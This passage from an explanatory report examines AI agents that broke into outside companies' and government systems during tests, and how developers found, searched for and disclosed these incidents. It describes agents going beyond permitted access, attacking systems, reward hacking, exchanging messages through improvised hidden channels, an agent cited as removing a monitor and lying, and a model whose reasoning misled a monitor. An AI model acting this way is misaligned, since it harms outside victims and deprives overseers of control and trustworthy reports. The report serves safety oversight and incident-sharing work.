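Journalists played a part in the other two disclosures. Meta confirmed its case after Mann reported it in The Information, citing unnamed sources, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google, when asked by The Wall Street Journal, confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies, according to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

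| Developer | Intrusion | Disclosure | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | An alert, then a comparison of records with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | By early August | 5 August | A report in The Information |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | 9 September | Collecting records for METR |
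| Google | May | 18 September | An inquiry from The Wall Street Journal |

The Associated Press timeline gives the dates on which Meta and Google disclosed their cases, but not when either company first searched its records.

### A shared tendency or a shared cause

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google had a common cause outside the models, so four developers having the same kind of incident is weaker evidence than it might seem that their models share a tendency to break into things. The incidents at these three companies happened in tests by one contractor, Irregular, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

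OpenAI's case was different because its agents got around restrictions. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from this one.

The chance of an intrusion in any one run is

P(model can reach outside systems) × P(model breaks in, if it can reach them).

A contractor's mistake can make open connections more common in several developers' tests at once, while a tendency shared by the models affects how often a model with a connection breaks in. Suppose that one run in 1,000 has an open connection and that a model with one breaks in 30 per cent of the time. That gives three intrusions per 10,000 runs. If the contractor seals its tests so that only one run in 100,000 has a connection, the rate falls to three in a million, but a model with a connection still breaks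 in 30 per cent of the time.

The six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents can't be used to estimate the second factor. They are about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched, but those were runs in which Claude *might* have reached the internet, and in many of them it may have had no opportunity to do so.

Anthropic's view of the cause changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because it had told Claude there was no internet access and Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. When researchers edited the record of Claude Mythos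 5's run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another incident supports this view, because it involved neither Irregular nor a mistaken connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately provided internet access. After an internal review, Anthropic said in October that once the attack had begun, the model had been very hard to turn away from it, even when told that it was dealing with real people.

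These results concern Claude, but there is some evidence that models from different companies share a trigger, which is a task they can't complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. In Anthropic's January incident, Muncaster reports, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test setup prevented it from stopping. In two of the other incidents, the model also had trouble reaching its intended target.

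A common trigger would suggest a common origin in training. Several developers have also seen reward hacking, in which a coding agent scores well without doing the task as intended, and OpenAI considers it present in all current frontier language models. Anthropic tested whether training that rewards cheating could lead to worse behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations based partly on OpenAI's published account. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause, and an experiment at one company can't show what caused the incidents at another. To find out whether the tendency is shared,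 someone would have to give several developers' models the same impossible tasks in the same sealed environment.

### Records that nobody had read

The intrusions were visible failures by the first section's definition, but someone had to read the logs to notice them. Anthropic's staff recognised three incidents within a day of starting to look. By then, the record of the April incident had gone unrecognised for about three months and the one from January for about seven.

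Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of including at least one, and a random sample of 10 per cent has a 47 per cent chance. An automated scan can cover every record, but someone has to specify what to search for. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search for unexpected internet access.

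An output that nobody reads has an r of zero in the formula for the expected wait until the first report, however obvious the failure would be to a reader. A public chatbot has a user in every conversation, but an agent in a test may work for hours without anyone watching. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The victims were the only other people who could have noticed, and only some of them did.

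Reading alone is not enough either. OpenAI's staff looked at some of the warning signs in May, June and early July, but did not understand their significance or did not pass them to someone who did.

Several developers' models had the same problem, but this did not help anyone discover it before July. By then, models from at least three developers had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's had done so in January and April, Google's in May, and an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The similarity mattered once the first case was public, because other companies then had reason to suspect their own models. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have found the incidents. Anthropic began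 its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and gives the announcement as its reason. It calls the review proactive, which is fair in the sense that no victim had complained.

### How to search for the same failure elsewhere

A developer that discovers a failure first needs to describe it well enough for others to reproduce it. A useful description covers the conditions in which the failure occurred, what the model did, and the trace this leaves in a log. For these intrusions, the conditions include a task with no permitted solution, no clear limits on where the model may look, and a false statement that the model has no internet access. The trace is a connection to a public internet address. A developer can publish all of this without giving the steps of an attack. Anthropic has also released the record of the Mythos 5 run for others to study, although in July it withheld the other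 records to protect the organisations affected.

The next step is to test other models under those conditions. Anthropic built simulations from its own incidents and those of other companies. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30 per cent. Another developer whose model failed 30 per cent of the time would almost certainly see the failure within a few dozen runs. If the model failed only 1 per cent of the time, the developer would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, by the rule of three.

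Developers should search their old records at the same time, because testing today's model can't show what an earlier one did. After missing the January incident, Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 records to about 481 million, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

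The four known incidents served as a small test of the search, much like the planted faults in the previous section. The search found all four, but this is weak evidence that it catches most such incidents. A search that catches a fraction q of them will find all four with probability q⁴, which is 5 per cent when q is 0.47. The search could therefore be missing about half of all similar incidents, and the result is even weaker evidence about incidents of other kinds.

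OpenAI searched millions of old runs and found that, in rare cases, agents had already learned to exchange messages through improvised channels during the training of some models, including the one mainly responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. In one of that model's training runs, the overall rate of such messages stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, became much more common. A search that began with the first known intrusion would have missed this earlier behaviour.

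Developers should also report searches that find nothing. If they publish only the incidents they find, a company that searched thoroughly and found four will appear less safe than one that never searched. Anthropic announced in August that it had looked through recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test software to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, without harm to anyone outside. This result suggests where the danger was greatest and gives other developers a result to compare with their own. To judge such a result, readers need to know how many records the developer searched, how it chose them, and how many known cases the search caught.

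### Testing and reporting across companies

Companies can also test each other's models without waiting for an incident. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from both companies except o3. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

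The exercise therefore found one failure that both companies' models shared and several differences between them. Sycophancy was easy to look for by then, because the GPT-4o episode had drawn attention to it a few months earlier. Such an exchange is most useful when the two companies have different tests, because each can then look for failures that the other has not thought of, but both will still miss failures that neither has a test for.

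Government testers can run the same test on several companies' models before release. In May, the US Commerce Department announced agreements to do this with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the announcement later disappeared from the department's website (Fortune, 2026). Such access can depend on the developer's goodwill. According to Muncaster, the Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute.

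Rules for reporting incidents are still at an early stage. OpenAI said in September that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing, and that it was working on one. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that on 16 October three US government bodies, including the standards agency NIST, published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls. It also describes a Senate bill, S. 5601, which would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report certain security incidents within 72 hours but has not become law. A report to a government helps other developers only if the government passes on enough detail for them to test their own models. Public lists have the same limitation. For example,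 OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an AI-generated summary that identifies the kind of incident, which is enough for counting incidents but not for building a test.

### Secrecy

While a company keeps an incident to itself, the others don't know to search. If Google or Irregular had noticed and announced the May intrusions that month, Anthropic could have started its search about two months earlier, and Irregular could have corrected its tests before July. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the intrusion into the health statistics portal, which became public three months after it happened.

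Companies have good reasons for some delay. Details of an intrusion can help attackers, and victims need time to secure their systems. These reasons justify withholding names and methods, but a developer can warn others about the conditions under which the failure occurred without revealing either.

Sometimes outsiders find the evidence first. In September a group called Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 messages from AI agents on a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Transluce, a research lab, found traces of attempted attacks on American and Canadian government websites. It could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled other activity it had linked to the company. Outsiders can search public websites for traces, but they usually need the developer's records to confirm which model left them. After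 its own review, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

### Tests too close to the first example

Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests, a sensible place to start after the incident at Hugging Face. But agents have since turned out to misbehave in ordinary tasks too. The messages on the German wiki came from agents doing web research. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. A search for hacking would not have covered that. Correcting one contractor's tests also doesn't protect against mistakes by others. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October during an evaluation by a different company, Trajectory Labs. The agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff,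 but did not access private data.

A test that copies the first incident also becomes less informative once developers have trained their models to handle that incident. A model that does better on the test may have become more careful in general, or may only have learned this particular situation. Testers can distinguish these two explanations by keeping the suspected trigger and changing everything else. If the suspected trigger is an impossible task, they could use an impossible accounting task or a database that the model can't open, as well as another hacking exercise.

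These incidents pose another problem for simulations. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This could reflect the same biased reasoning as before or an accurate reading of the situation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

### When developers share the assumption that hid the failure

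The intrusions went unnoticed partly because people assumed that a test with made-up targets could do no harm outside the test. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test environment was sealed, so neither had much reason to check the logs for connections to the internet. Another developer with the same belief would also have skipped that check, so comparing procedures with that developer would have revealed no disagreement. OpenAI's incident gave everyone reason to doubt the belief.

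AI monitors can also make such an assumption. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour. They caught the other incidents in the test but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company's live monitors, however, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the classifiers it uses to block dangerous cyber activity in a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped the three incidents it examined in depth. A monitor that checks actions against a fixed list of permitted systems doesn't need to rely on the model's account of where it is.

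Outside reviewers can question assumptions that a company's own staff take for granted, if the company gives them enough access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope of the review (METR, 2026). METR's broader agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and covers interviews with employees and records from outside the period of the incidents. A reviewer that works with several developers can recognise at one company what it has already seen at another, but anything it fails to consider may go unexamined at all of them.
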